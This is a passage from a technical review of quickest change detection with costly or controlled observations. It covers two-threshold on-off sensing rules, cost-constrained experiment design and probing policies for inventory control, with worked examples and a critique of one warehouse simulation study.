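Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, give the observer in Shiryaev's problem the option to skip observations. They have in mind battery-powered sensors that must last for months, for example in a seabird colony where people would disturb the birds. The observer wants a short delay, few false alarms and few observations before the change. A Lagrangian puts a price on the last two:

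$$\min\; E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]+\lambda_f\,P(\tau<\Gamma)+\lambda_e\,E[\text{observations before }\Gamma].$$

Here $\lambda_f$ is the penalty for a false alarm and $\lambda_e$ the penalty for an observation. If, for some pair of penalties, the policy that minimises delay plus penalties exactly meets the limits on false alarms and observations, it also has the shortest delay within those limits. Observations after the change are not counted.

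Even when the observer skips an observation, the belief rises from $p$ to $\bar p=p+\rho(1-p)$. A look then moves it up or down to some $p'$. Let $J(p)$ be the lowest expected cost from belief $p$ onwards. Looking pays if it lowers the later cost by at least its price:

$$J(\bar p)-E[J(p')]\;\ge\;\lambda_e(1-p).$$

The factor $1-p$ appears because the observer incurs the cost only if the change has not yet happened. The left side is never negative because $J$ is concave and the mean of $p'$ is $\bar p$, so spreading the belief around $\bar p$ cannot raise the expected cost.

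A two-threshold policy skips observations while the belief $p$ is below $B$, observes while $p$ is between $B$ and $A$, and declares a change above $A$. In the shop where the share of buyers may rise from 20% to 50%, with $\rho=0.01$ and $B=0.2$, the shopkeeper ignores the first 23 visitors. By then the belief has risen to 20.6%, so the shopkeeper watches the 24th. If this visitor buys, the belief jumps to 41% and the shopkeeper keeps watching. If not, it drops to 14.6% and the shopkeeper can ignore the next seven visitors; stronger evidence against a change would lower the belief further and allow a longer skip.

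The inequality does not guarantee that looking is worthwhile on a single interval ending at the upper threshold, because its left side is a difference between two concave functions, which need not be concave. Banerjee and Veeravalli therefore solved the problem numerically for many settings. In one, the mean of normally distributed observations with variance 1 shifts from 0 to 0.75, and $\rho=0.05$. Looking is worthwhile for beliefs between 0.31 and 0.96, but the observer already declares a change at 0.88, so two thresholds are optimal.

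Banerjee and Veeravalli also found a counterexample, in which the mean shifts from 0 to 1 and $\rho=0.7$. Looking is worthwhile only when the belief that the change has happened is between 0.93 and 0.973, while the threshold for declaring a change is 0.986. As the belief rises, the optimal policy is to skip, look, skip again and declare, which is Ross's pattern of four regions. But a 70% chance of change at every step is far higher than in most applications, and the observer hardly ever looks anyway, because without data the belief rises through 0.70, 0.91 and 0.973 to 0.992 and nearly skips the range in which looking is worthwhile. In every counterexample they found, $\rho$ was large and the number of observations before the change was close to zero.

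### What the lower threshold costs

Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that the two-threshold policy is first-order optimal for any fixed limit on observations. To first order, it detects the change as quickly as Shiryaev's rule, which observes at every step. This is because the evidence after the change pushes the belief upwards, so the belief is below $B$ for only a limited time. The climb to $A$ takes ever longer as the false-alarm limit tightens, so the time below $B$ becomes a negligible share of the total.

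When false alarms are rare, $A$ sets the probability of a false alarm and $B$ sets the number of observations. In one simulation with $A$ at 99%, raising $B$ from 10% to 70% left the probability of a false alarm at 0.64%.

With a mean shift from 0 to 1 and a moderate false-alarm probability of 0.01%, the policy could skip up to 25% of the observations before the change with almost no extra delay, and up to 70% with 10% more delay. Skipping at random does much worse when changes are rare, because it also skips observations after the change. Skipping half of all observations at random halves the information rate and so nearly doubles the delay.

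A tight limit on observations gives different results. The next table shows delays, in steps, for a policy that observes only 7.5% of the time before the change, with $\rho=0.05$ and a mean shift of 0.75. The last column gives Banerjee and Veeravalli's approximation for an observer who never skips an observation.

| Probability of a false alarm | Delay with two thresholds | Delay without skipping |
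|---|---|---|
| $4.3\times10^{-3}$ | 30 | 13 |
| $7.9\times10^{-5}$ | 42 | 25 |
| $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | 54 | 37 |
| $1.2\times10^{-22}$ | 165 | 149 |

The lower threshold, here a belief of 73%, adds about 17 steps to the detection delay at any false-alarm level. The ratio of the two delays approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer, but it gets within about 10% of 1 only at false-alarm rates lower than any application would need. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weak reason to choose a policy that rarely takes observations.

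### The exact theorem in continuous time

*A Quickest Detection Problem with an Observation Cost* (Dalang and Shiryaev, 2015) proves that two thresholds are exactly optimal in a continuous version of the problem. The observer watches a Brownian motion (a continuous random path) that gains a constant drift $r$ at the change point. The noise has a known size $\sigma$, so the information rate is $I=r^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per unit of time. The change arrives at a known constant rate $\rho$. A false alarm costs 1, each unit of delay costs $c$, and each unit of observation time costs $k$, both before and after the change.

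The form of the optimal policy depends on the price of observation. If

$$k<\frac{\rho\,c\,I}{(c+\rho)^2},$$

the observer should wait while the belief is at most $B$, observe while it lies between $B$ and $A$, and declare a change at $A$. (Dalang and Shiryaev use the two letters the other way round.) The lower threshold has a simple formula:

$$B=\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,k}{c\,I}}.$$

The upper threshold, $A$, solves an equation that has no closed-form solution. As the observation cost increases, the lower threshold, $B$, rises and $A$ falls until they meet at $\rho/(c+\rho)$. At any higher observation cost, the observer should never take an observation and should declare a change when the belief rises to that level.

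Suppose a false alarm costs 1,000, a day of delay 20 and a day of observation 2.50. Suppose also that the change arrives at a rate of 1% a day and causes a drift half the size of the noise, so $I=0.125$. The observer should then start observing when the belief that the change has happened reaches 10%. If observation cost 10 a day, this threshold would be 20%. Above about 27.80 a day, the observer should raise the alarm without observing, after 41 days, when the belief reaches one third.

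The formula for $B$ follows from a short calculation. Let $g(p)$ be the lowest expected cost from belief $p$. While the observer waits, the belief rises at rate $\rho(1-p)$ and delay costs accumulate at rate $cp$. The fall in $g$ must balance those costs exactly:

$$\rho(1-p)\,g'(p)+c\,p=0.$$

While the observer looks, there are two more terms, one for the random movement of the belief and one for the price of observation:

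$$\rho(1-p)\,g'(p)+I\,p^2(1-p)^2\,g''(p)+c\,p+k=0.$$

Above $A$, the observer stops and incurs a loss of $g(p)=1-p$. Dalang and Shiryaev guess that the three pieces join smoothly, with matching values and slopes at both thresholds and matching curvature at $B$. These five conditions determine the two thresholds and the three constants that come from solving the equations. Subtracting the first equation from the second at $p=B$ gives $I B^2(1-B)^2g''(B)+k=0$. The first equation also gives $g''(p)=-(c/\rho)/(1-p)^2$. Together they yield $k=c\,I\,B^2/\rho$, which is the formula above. The value of looking therefore grows with the square of the belief and equals $k$ at $B$.

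A guess that fits the equations still needs a proof that no other policy does better. Dalang and Shiryaev add $g$ at the current belief to the costs paid so far, and show that the expected total never falls under any policy. No policy can therefore cost less than $g$. Under the two-threshold policy the expected total stays constant, so that policy costs exactly $g$.

At $B$, the observer would have to switch the sensor on and off infinitely often, and the belief spends a positive amount of time exactly at $B$. The optimal policy exists only in the weak formulation, which lets the noise be constructed along with the policy. If the noise is given in advance, there is in general no exact optimum. But policies that increase observation gradually just above $B$ get as close to the same cost as desired, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

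The exact result depends on the sensor's cost being proportional to the time it is on. In *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (Bayraktar, Ekström and Guo, 2021), each look has a fixed cost, so the observer looks only at separate times and must choose when to look next. Each look shows the current position of the path, including everything that has accumulated since the last look, whereas in Dalang and Shiryaev's model whatever happens while the sensor is off is lost. An observer with no looks left may still wait before raising the alarm, and the belief at which to raise it is again $\rho/(c+\rho)$.

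### Two experiments and no prior

All of these policies use a prior to raise the belief that a change has occurred while the sensor is off. The CUSUM statistic does not rise without observations, so a sensor that was switched off would never be switched back on. In *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) solve this by having the observer choose at each step between a costly experiment with a high information rate and a cheaper one with a lower rate, such as a video camera and a motion sensor. They limit the share of time that the costly experiment runs before the change.

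Their rule, the two-experiment CUSUM, works with a statistic $D$ and an upper threshold $A$. The lower threshold is zero.

1. Start at $D=0$ with the better experiment, and add the log-likelihood ratio of each observation to $D$. Declare a change if $D$ exceeds $A$.
2. If $D$ falls below zero, switch to the cheap experiment. Multiply the undershoot, the distance by which $D$ fell below zero, by a chosen factor $a$. The result sets a floor below zero.
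3. Run an ordinary CUSUM on the cheap observations from this floor, so that $D$ can rise but never drop below it.
4. Return to the better experiment, with $D$ reset to zero, as soon as $D$ climbs above zero or the cheap experiment has supplied $N$ observations in a row.

In Lubenia and Banerjee's main example, the mean shifts from 0 to 1 in the better experiment and from 0 to 0.75 in the cheap one, with variance 1 in both. Suppose $a=1$ and $N=2$. A first observation of $-0.3$ contributes $-0.8$, so $D$ falls to $-0.8$ and the observer switches to the cheap experiment. Cheap observations of 1.0 and 0.2 contribute $0.47$ and $-0.13$, which brings $D$ to $-0.46$. The observer has now taken the two cheap observations allowed, so $D$ returns to zero and the better experiment resumes. With these settings, each experiment runs about half the time before the change. A larger $a$ lowers the floor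 and keeps the observer on the cheap experiment for longer, up to the cap.

Setting $A=\log\gamma$ guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least $\gamma$, whatever the values of $a$ and $N$. The observer can therefore tune $a$ and $N$ to use the better experiment for any desired share of the time. By Lorden's worst-case measure, the delay is longer than that of a CUSUM that always uses the better experiment, and the difference is a constant that does not depend on $A$.

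The cap matters because Lorden's criterion measures delay under the worst possible pre-change observations, which can produce an enormous undershoot just before the change. Without a cap, the observer might then stay with the cheap experiment almost indefinitely. The cap limits the wasted time to $N$ steps. But a low share for the better experiment requires a high cap. Every visit to the better experiment lasts at least one step, so to use it only 1% of the time, the observer needs $N$ to be at least 99, which adds at least 99 steps to the worst-case delay. As with the on-off rule, the extra delay is constant in theory but can exceed the delay it is added to.

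Lubenia and Banerjee compare their two-experiment CUSUM with a rule that picks an experiment by tossing a coin. Both rules use the better experiment half the time, but the two-experiment CUSUM had the shorter delay in their simulations. The delay law suggests how large this advantage becomes when false alarms are very rare. The better experiment yields 0.50 nats per observation and the cheap one 0.28, so the coin-tossing rule averages 0.39 and takes about 28% longer to detect the change than always using the better experiment would. For the two-experiment CUSUM, the corresponding percentage shrinks towards zero as false alarms become rarer.

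The same construction extends to any number of experiments, each with its own cap, and can include the option of running no experiment. When no experiment is run, the statistic rises by a fixed amount $\mu$ per step until the next experiment, so $\mu$ takes the place of the prior in the Bayesian rule.

### When the new distribution is unknown

An observer who knows only roughly what a change would look like can prepare for the version that is hardest to detect. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, do this for an on-off CUSUM. If the mean may rise from 0 to any value of 0.75 or more, the hardest case is 0.75, because every larger shift tends to produce stronger evidence even in a statistic designed for 0.75. The observer computes the statistic for this case and skips observations whenever it is negative. To look at most half the time,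 the observer can let the statistic recover by about 0.28 per skipped step, so an undershoot of 0.8 leads to three skipped observations. As false alarms become rare, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay across the possible changes, to first order. The method needs a single hardest case to exist, and it is somewhat slower than it could be when the actual change is larger.

The problem is harder when the best place to look depends on what has changed. Suppose an observer monitors ten channels but can see only one at a time. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, study this kind of problem with finitely many actions and possible changes. Their procedure estimates the type of change from the most recent $w$ observations, then takes the action that would be most informative if the estimate were right. It updates a CUSUM statistic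 on the same assumption and declares a change when the statistic reaches $\log\gamma$.

At a few scheduled times, the observer instead picks an action at random. This is necessary because some actions cannot correct a wrong estimate. Watching channel 1 gives no clue as to whether channel 2 or channel 3 has changed. The limited window also has a purpose, as a long record from before the change would bias the estimate. If the window grows with $\log\gamma$, but more slowly, and the random choices become an ever smaller share of it, then

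$$\text{detection delay}\approx\frac{\log\gamma}{\max_a I_a},$$

where $I_a$ is the information rate of action $a$ for the change that has actually happened. To first order, the observer does as well as one who knew from the start what to look for. An observer who explored on a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of all steps would lose a factor of about $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ for good.

In a simulation with ten channels, the mean rose by 0.5 in two of them and by 1 in a third, which made the third four times as informative as either of the other two. With windows of 10 and 20 observations, the procedure had a shorter average delay than a greedy rule that stays with one channel until its evidence falls to zero or triggers an alarm. The longer window did better than the shorter one once false alarms were rare enough.

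This procedure has no lower threshold because every action costs the same, so the observer has no reason to choose a less informative one while suspicion is low. A second threshold becomes useful only when more informative actions cost more.

### When a probe also moves the state

The pastry shop still fits the costly-sensor model quite well. A third pastry loses 1.0 a day before the change and gains 0.5 a day after it, but it doesn't affect demand or the next morning's options. If the goods keep overnight, however, unsold items become part of the next day's stock, so the agent is switching between control policies rather than turning a sensor on and off.

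The cost of a probe now depends on the state. An extra order costs little when the shelves are nearly empty and a lot when they are full, so the best belief threshold $B$ for starting to probe may differ from one stock level to another. The cost of a false alarm can also vary with the stock level, since an agent that wrongly adopts the new policy must later work off the stock it has built up. The agent also cannot always stop probing immediately. It can switch off a sensor at once, but if it has surplus stock in a warehouse, it continues to test for high demand until the surplus is sold.

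The argument that probing never raises later costs also fails, because it assumes that probing and earning lead to futures that differ only in what the observer knows. If they lead to different stock levels, probing may leave the observer better informed but in a worse position, so even a probe with no immediate cost can be a mistake.

Choosing the most informative action at each step can also fail. Veeravalli and colleagues assume that, given the current action, an observation does not depend on the past, and they leave dependent observations and unequal action costs to future work. In a warehouse with long delivery times, an order gives no information until it arrives. The agent may have to take several uninformative steps to reach a stock level at which it can detect a change, and a rule that looks only one step ahead would never take the first of them.

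Finally, a constant extra delay reduces discounted reward. The 17 extra steps in Banerjee and Veeravalli's table are negligible in the asymptotic theorems because the total delay grows without limit as false alarms become rarer. An agent that earns reward has no reason to push false alarms towards zero, so its total delay stays moderate and the extra steps still matter. In the pastry shop with $\beta=0.99$, a further 17 days of delay would lose about 24 in profit, valued at the day of the change, which is more than the Bayesian optimum's largest regret over all change points (21.2).

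## Inventory control with known demand models: the two-threshold switching policy

In 2016 Banerjee and colleagues proposed a two-threshold policy for problems in which a probe also changes the state. They tested it on a simulated warehouse that keeps unsold goods overnight. The agent is given the demand distributions before and after the change, but not when the change happens.

### From one threshold to two

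The two-threshold policy is a response to an earlier single-switch method from *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng, 2014). Hadoux and colleagues took a reinforcement-learning method that learns an unknown set of possible dynamics and is designed to detect switches between them, and replaced its detection step with tests from sequential statistics. These tests need fewer parameters and are easier to tune, and the new method did better on several problems. But the agent always follows the best policy for the dynamics it believes are in force, so the test can use only the data that policy produces. Banerjee and colleagues call this approach naive because the agent never chooses actions for the evidence they yield.

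Their agent computes three policies in advance: the earning policy $\pi_0$, the new policy $\pi_1$ and a probing policy $\pi_{KL}$. It also needs two thresholds, $B<A$, and a detection statistic. With a geometric prior, this is the Shiryaev statistic $R$, the odds that the change has occurred, divided by $\rho$. The agent then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with $R=0$ and follow $\pi_0$.
2. After each transition, update $R$ with the transition's likelihood ratio.
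3. If $R\le B$, choose the next action with $\pi_0$.
4. If $B<R\le A$, choose it with $\pi_{KL}$. The agent goes back to $\pi_0$ whenever $R$ falls to $B$ or below.
5. If $R>A$, adopt $\pi_1$ for good.

For example, a warehouse might have room for 20 units, with daily demand that is Poisson with mean 2 before the change and uniform from 0 to 20 after it. The earning policy restocks to 5 units every morning, $\rho$ is 0.01, and the thresholds, chosen for illustration, are $B=10$ and $A=1{,}000$. After a period of low demand, $R$ is 0.3. Then all 5 units sell in a day, which happens on 5% of days before the change and 76% of days after it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 14.5, and $R$ rises to 19, which corresponds to a 16% probability that the change has happened. Because $R$ is now above $B$, the agent fills the warehouse. If 12 units sell the next day, $R$ exceeds 800,000 and the agent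 adopts the new policy. If only 2 sell, $R$ drops to 3.5 and the agent returns to the earning policy.

A single-switch agent with the same upper threshold would have restocked to 5 again. A second sellout would have raised $R$ to 292 and a third to about 4,300, so this agent would have needed three sellouts in a row to reach the threshold.

Setting $A=B$ removes the middle range and gives the single-switch rule. With $B=0$, the agent probes from the second step until the alarm, because the Shiryaev statistic is positive after the first observation. The same holds for the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which the agent can use when it has no prior. With CUSUM, the agent still earns whenever the statistic returns to zero, which happens repeatedly before the change.

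Banerjee and colleagues treat both thresholds as free parameters and choose them based on reward rather than a target false-alarm rate. Their mistaken formula for converting a false-alarm probability into a threshold for $R$ therefore does not matter here.

### What the probing policy maximises

In each state, the probing policy takes the action with the most expected evidence about the change:

$$\pi_{KL}(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_{s'}T_1(s,a,s')\log\frac{T_1(s,a,s')}{T_0(s,a,s')}.$$

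The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a single transition. Banerjee and colleagues write that this policy leads to the quickest detection, but in general that is not true. Detection delay depends on the long-run information rate,

$$I_\pi=\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\sum_{s'}T_1(s,\pi(s),s')\log\frac{T_1(s,\pi(s),s')}{T_0(s,\pi(s),s')},$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ after the change. The greedy formula maximises the inner sum and ignores the effect of the action on $\mu_\pi$.

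A greedy trader can lose a great deal this way. Suppose a day of sales yields 0.1 nats of information about whether tastes have changed in the village and 0.5 nats in the city, while the drive to the city takes a day and yields none. The trader compares 0.1 with 0 every morning and stays in the village forever, although after one day of driving, each day of sales would yield five times as much information.

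Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, avoid the problem by maximising evidence over whole policies, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. They study how to distinguish fixed hypotheses rather than detect a change, but the same calculation works here. Finding the best long-run probing policy becomes an ordinary Markov decision process under $M_1$, with each action's expected evidence as its reward, and is no harder than finding $\pi_1$.

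A greedy choice can slow detection even when nothing physical moves. *Active Sampling for the Quickest Detection of Markov Networks* (2017) examines a network of correlated measurements that the observer can take only one at a time. The greedy rule can stay in one part of the network until it has measured everything there, and it is not optimal even asymptotically. The paper's alternative rule scores each measurement together with those that could follow it, by average information per measurement. One-step information remains a common criterion where a choice has no such after-effects. For example, *FAST* (2026) uses it to choose where to observe a curve.

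In the warehouse problem, maximising the divergence greedily at each step also maximises its long-run rate. Let $y$ be the stock after the morning's order and $w$ the day's demand, so that the agent sees $\min(w,y)$ units sold. The sales from a larger stock $y'$ determine what they would have been with $y$, since $\min(w,y)=\min(\min(w,y'),y)$. Observations with the larger stock therefore contain all the information in observations with the smaller one, and the divergence cannot fall as $y$ rises. The greedy policy thus fills the warehouse to its capacity $N$. Because orders arrive immediately, the agent can do this from any state, so it collects as much evidence as possible at every step and no other policy can have a higher long-run rate.

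The argument holds whatever the two demand distributions are, so *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) calls keeping the shelves full a universal policy for detecting changes in demand. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) has a similar result for sensors that save energy by not reporting every reading. A sensor that uses more energy on reporting provides more divergence and so allows faster detection when false alarms are rare. The warehouse result, however, requires immediate delivery and demand that does not depend on how much stock is on display.

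Full shelves are also expensive. In the example above, with a holding cost of 5 per unit per day and a penalty of 200 per lost sale, filling the warehouse once while demand is still low costs nearly 300, of which only about 75 falls on the first day because the surplus takes about a week to sell. Restocking to 10 units would cost about 35 and still yield 5.2 nats of evidence on the first day if demand has risen, compared with 9.1 for a full warehouse. The extra evidence is rarely worth the additional cost, because 5.2 nats typically multiplies the odds by about 180 already.

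A fuller warehouse would also lose fewer sales if demand has risen, but at a belief of 16% that benefit averages only about 84 on the first day. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli's criterion suits such cases better because it maximises the ratio of long-run evidence to long-run control cost. Banerjee and colleagues account for the cost of evidence only through the choice of $B$.

### When faster evidence pays for the probes

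The delay law suggests a rough estimate of what the second threshold saves. After the change, the logarithm of the statistic climbs to $\log B$ at the earning policy's rate and from there to $\log A$ at the probing policy's rate:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log B}{I_{\pi_0}}+\frac{\log(A/B)}{I_{\text{probe}}}.$$

This is a heuristic that assumes the statistic is near 1 when the change occurs and never falls back below $B$ afterwards. It also ignores jumps past the thresholds.

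Suppose the earning policy yields 0.05 nats of information per step and the probing policy yields 0.5. Each step of probing costs 0.2, each step of delay costs 1, and the change comes after about 1,000 steps. With $A=10{,}000$, the single-switch rule takes $9.21/0.05\approx184$ steps to detect the change. Switching to probing at a lower threshold of $B=100$ cuts this to $92+9=101$ steps, a saving of 83.

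An agent that probes for a share $f$ of the time before the change loses $0.2\times1{,}000\times f=200f$ in reward. This loss cancels the gain when $200f=83$, or $f\approx41\%$. If the change came after about 10,000 steps and the ratio of the thresholds stayed the same, the break-even share would be about 4%.

How much an agent really probes depends on $B$. For the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, a continuous approximation gives an answer. Before the change, $R$ then behaves like a random path with a steady upward drift of 1 and random movements of size $R\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is $I_{\pi_0}$ below $B$ and $I_{\text{probe}}$ above it. (This takes the evidence against a change before it happens to be as strong as the evidence for it afterwards.) The long-run density of such a path is proportional to $e^{h(R)}/(IR^2)$, with $h'(R)=1/(IR^2)$. Integrating it above and below $B$, and ignoring the upper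 threshold, gives

$$f\approx1-e^{-1/(I_{\text{probe}}B)}.$$

With $B=100$ the agent would probe only about 2% of the time, far less than the break-even share. A lower $B$ therefore does better still:

| Lower threshold $B$ | Detection delay | Time spent probing before the change | Cost of those probes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (single switch) | 184 | 0% | 0 | 184 |
| 100 | 101 | 2% | 4 | 105 |
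| 20 | 72 | 10% | 19 | 91 |
| 5 | 47 | 33% | 66 | 113 |
| 0 (always probing) | 18 | 100% | 200 | 218 |

In this example, constant probing is worse than never probing, while the best intermediate policy costs half as much as the single switch. The total cost changes little for $B$ between 20 and 100, so the agent doesn't have to find the best value exactly.

All five rows have the same guarantee against false alarms. Before the change, the likelihood ratio averages at most 1 under every action, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least $A$ however the agent chooses its actions.

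The saving is proportional to $1/I_{\pi_0}-1/I_{\text{probe}}$. It is zero when the earning policy is as informative as the probing policy, and small when both are informative enough to detect a change within a few steps. Banerjee and colleagues accordingly state that their policy can do better only if the two rates differ greatly. They add that late detection must also be costly enough to noticeably affect the total.

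### An earning policy that reveals nothing

The Shiryaev and Shiryaev-Roberts statistics rise with time even when $I_{\pi_0}=0$ and the observations give no evidence of a change. The formula above omits this growth, so it gives an infinite delay in that case. Under a single-switch rule, the growth eventually makes the agent adopt the new policy without any evidence, whereas a two-threshold rule makes it probe first.

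In the pastry shop, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic rises by 1 a day while two pastries are on the shelf, so with $B=13$ the shopkeeper puts out a third from day 15 until a day's sales show whether demand has changed. If all three sell, the statistic becomes infinite and the shopkeeper switches to five. If exactly two sell, the statistic returns to zero and the shopkeeper waits another 14 days before putting out a third again.

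These actions match the Bayesian optimum for this shop, provided $A$ is too high for a run of uninformative days to reach, so the two-threshold policy earns the optimal 253.4. The statistic uses no prior, but the choice of 13 does, because the best interval between checks depends on how often demand changes. The Shiryaev statistic gives the same schedule with $B=14$.

CUSUM fails here because it stays at zero, so the shopkeeper never puts out a third pastry and earns 190.0. The agent can fix this by adding a small constant to the statistic at every uninformative step, much as Lubenia and Banerjee do for steps on which no experiment runs. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for watching many data streams, describes the same technique for streams that the observer is not sampling. Small positive constants have worked better than zero in experiments, but there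 is no simple way to find the best value.

An agent may also not know which of its actions would reveal the change. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studies this case for an observer who earns no reward. The change affects only some of the actions, and the observer looks for them using upper confidence bounds, which favour actions it has tried too little to rule out. This problem does not arise in the warehouse, because full shelves reveal at least as much as any other stock level.

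### The warehouse experiment

Banerjee and colleagues simulated warehouses with room for $N=10$ or $N=20$ units. The state is the stock in hand and the action $a$ is the order, which arrives at once. Demand $w$ that exceeds the stock is lost. The expected cost of a day is

$$C(s,a)=E\big[c\,a+h\max(0,s+a-w)+p\max(0,w-s-a)\big],$$

with a purchase price $c=1$ per unit, a holding cost $h=5$ and a penalty $p$ of 100, 200 or 300 for each lost sale. Demand is Poisson with mean 2 until the change and follows a uniform distribution with a higher mean from then on. The change has a 1% chance of happening each day, and $\beta=0.99$.

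They compared five policies over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, including two switching rules that both used the Shiryaev statistic, an approximate POMDP solver, and a policy that orders at random. The random policy cost three to nine times as much as the oracle. The table gives the average discounted costs of the other policies. Its second-to-last column shows how much of the cost gap between the single-switch rule and the oracle the second threshold closed, as a share of that gap.

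| $N$ | $p$ | Oracle | Single switch | Two thresholds | Approximate POMDP solver | Gap closed | $I_{\max}$ / $I_{\pi_0}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 4,688 | 43% | 8.45 / 2.56 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 5,144 | 43% | 8.45 / 2.56 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 | 40% | 8.45 / 3.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 2,677 | 37% | 1.72 / 1.17 |
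| 10 | 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 2,876 | 38% | 1.72 / 1.42 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 | 29% | 1.72 / 1.61 |

The two-threshold policy had the second-lowest cost in every row, behind only the oracle. Its total cost was 8% to 11% lower than that of the single switch in the large warehouse and 4% to 6% lower in the small one. It closed the smallest share of the gap where the information rates differed least, as expected from the theory.

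For an agent without a prior, Banerjee and colleagues used the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. They set thresholds that keep each rule within a cost limit if no change occurs, then compared the rules' costs after an immediate change. The two-threshold policy again did better in the only case they tested, $N=20$ and $p=200$. There is no POMDP result for comparison because that method needs a prior.

### How much the results prove

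A single-switch rule is a two-threshold policy with $A=B$, so a perfect search over both thresholds can never do worse than a search over one. The sign of the difference is therefore expected in both experiments, and the simulations are useful for estimating its size.

That size may be somewhat exaggerated. Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that minimise cost and don't mention testing them on separate runs. If they tuned and measured on the same runs, the rule with more settings to try had more chances to do well by luck. They also give no standard errors.

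The standard errors can be estimated roughly. If the uniform demand in the large warehouse runs from 0 to 20, an oracle with $p=200$ costs about 22 a day before the change and 60 a day after it. Variation in the change date alone then gives the oracle's average cost over 1,000 runs a standard error of about 35. The averages for the other policies should vary more, because their delays are random too. Chance is still unlikely to explain savings of 401 to 646 over the single switch. The lead over the POMDP solver in the same warehouse is only 87 to 109, which chance could explain unless all policies faced the same change dates.

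The solver is a weak benchmark. In the small warehouse it did worse than the single switch at $p=100$ and $p=300$, so its policies there were not optimal. A true Bayesian optimum costs no more than any other policy that must infer the change from the same observations. Beating the solver is therefore little evidence that two thresholds come close to the optimum. Part of the remaining gap to the oracle is unavoidable, because no policy can detect a change in demand before customers arrive, but we can't tell from the experiment how large that part is.

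It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from information. In the last row of the table, full shelves yield only 7% more evidence per day than the earning policy, yet the second threshold closes 29% of the gap, which is probably more than faster evidence alone can explain.

A more likely explanation is that the probes are also good orders for the new demand. If the uniform demand runs from 0 to $N$, then with such high penalties for lost sales the new policy also restocks to $N$, or to $N-1$ in the first row, so it is almost the same as the probing policy. An agent whose statistic crosses $B$ therefore in effect adopts the new policy but can go back if the evidence turns against a change, whereas the single-switch agent cannot. Some of the gain may come from this ability to reverse a switch. A third rule that adopts $\pi_1$ at $B$ and returns to $\pi_0$ whenever the statistic falls again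 would separate this effect from that of probing, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Because of discounting, costs on the day of the change have on average half the weight of costs on the first day, as in the pastry shop. The single-switch rule's gap of 1,449 at $N=20$ and $p=200$ is therefore worth about 2,900 at the time of the change. If demand runs from 0 to 20, a day with only 5 units in stock costs about 1,100 more than a day with full shelves, mostly in lost sales. The single-switch rule's whole gap, including false alarms, is thus equivalent to nearly three days of delay, and the two-threshold policy's gap is equivalent to about one and a half.

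So the experiment covers cases where the change is detected within days and each day before detection is very costly. It does not test cases like the break-even example, where evidence accumulates over a hundred steps or more and the theory predicts the largest savings.

With $\beta=0.9$, three days of delay would add less than 300 to the total, so even these gains would have been hard to see. For this reason, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues later changed the criterion to restart discounting at the change point, so that a day of delay counts in full no matter when the change comes.

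### Several possible new models

An agent often knows the old demand distribution but not which of many others will replace it. For this case Banerjee and colleagues propose a generalised likelihood ratio, which uses whichever new model $\theta$ and start date fit the recent data best:

$$G_n=\sup_{k,\,\theta}\ \big[\log L_k(\theta)+\dots+\log L_n(\theta)\big].$$

Here $L_i(\theta)$ is the likelihood ratio $T_\theta/T_0$ of the $i$-th transition. The start date $k$ lies at most $m$ steps back, and $\theta$ must differ from the old model $\theta_0$ by at least $\varepsilon$, the smallest change worth detecting. When $G_n$ exceeds $A$, the agent adopts the optimal policy for the best-fitting $\theta$. If further changes may follow, it treats this model as the old one and starts again. This requires changes to be far enough apart for the agent to identify each new model.

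For probing, they suggest the action whose evidence is greatest in the worst case:

$$\pi_{KL}(s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{\|\theta-\theta_0\|\ge\varepsilon}\ \sum_{s'}T_\theta(s,a,s')\log\frac{T_\theta(s,a,s')}{T_0(s,a,s')}.$$

In the warehouse, the formula again selects full shelves, because they yield the most evidence whichever new demand distribution applies. In other problems it can fail to give any guidance. For example, a shop might be able to display only one of two products a day, when demand may rise for either one but not both. Displaying one product reveals nothing about a rise in demand for the other, so the worst-case evidence is zero for both actions and the formula does not favour either. Alternating between the products would yield half as much evidence as always displaying the one whose demand had risen, but a rule that assigns one fixed action to each state cannot alternate here.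 The shop needs either a random choice or a rule like that of Veeravalli and colleagues, who estimate which change has happened and occasionally try other actions in case the estimate is wrong.

The new statistic shares CUSUM's weakness. If the outcomes of the earning policy are equally probable under every model, each logarithm is zero and $G_n$ never rises, so the agent never starts to probe. Banerjee and colleagues left the analysis and testing of this extension to later work. If the earning policy may hide the change, an agent using this statistic would need to add a constant for uninformative steps or probe on a schedule.

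## Inventory control with a single switch and state-dependent thresholds

Banerjee and colleagues compared their two-threshold policy with a single-switch rule whose threshold they tuned by simulation. Dahlin and colleagues derived the best time for a single switch from the control problem. Their result is the strongest theoretical case for switching once, because their rule is exactly optimal within its class for an approximation to regret and has no thresholds to tune.

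### From regret to two costs

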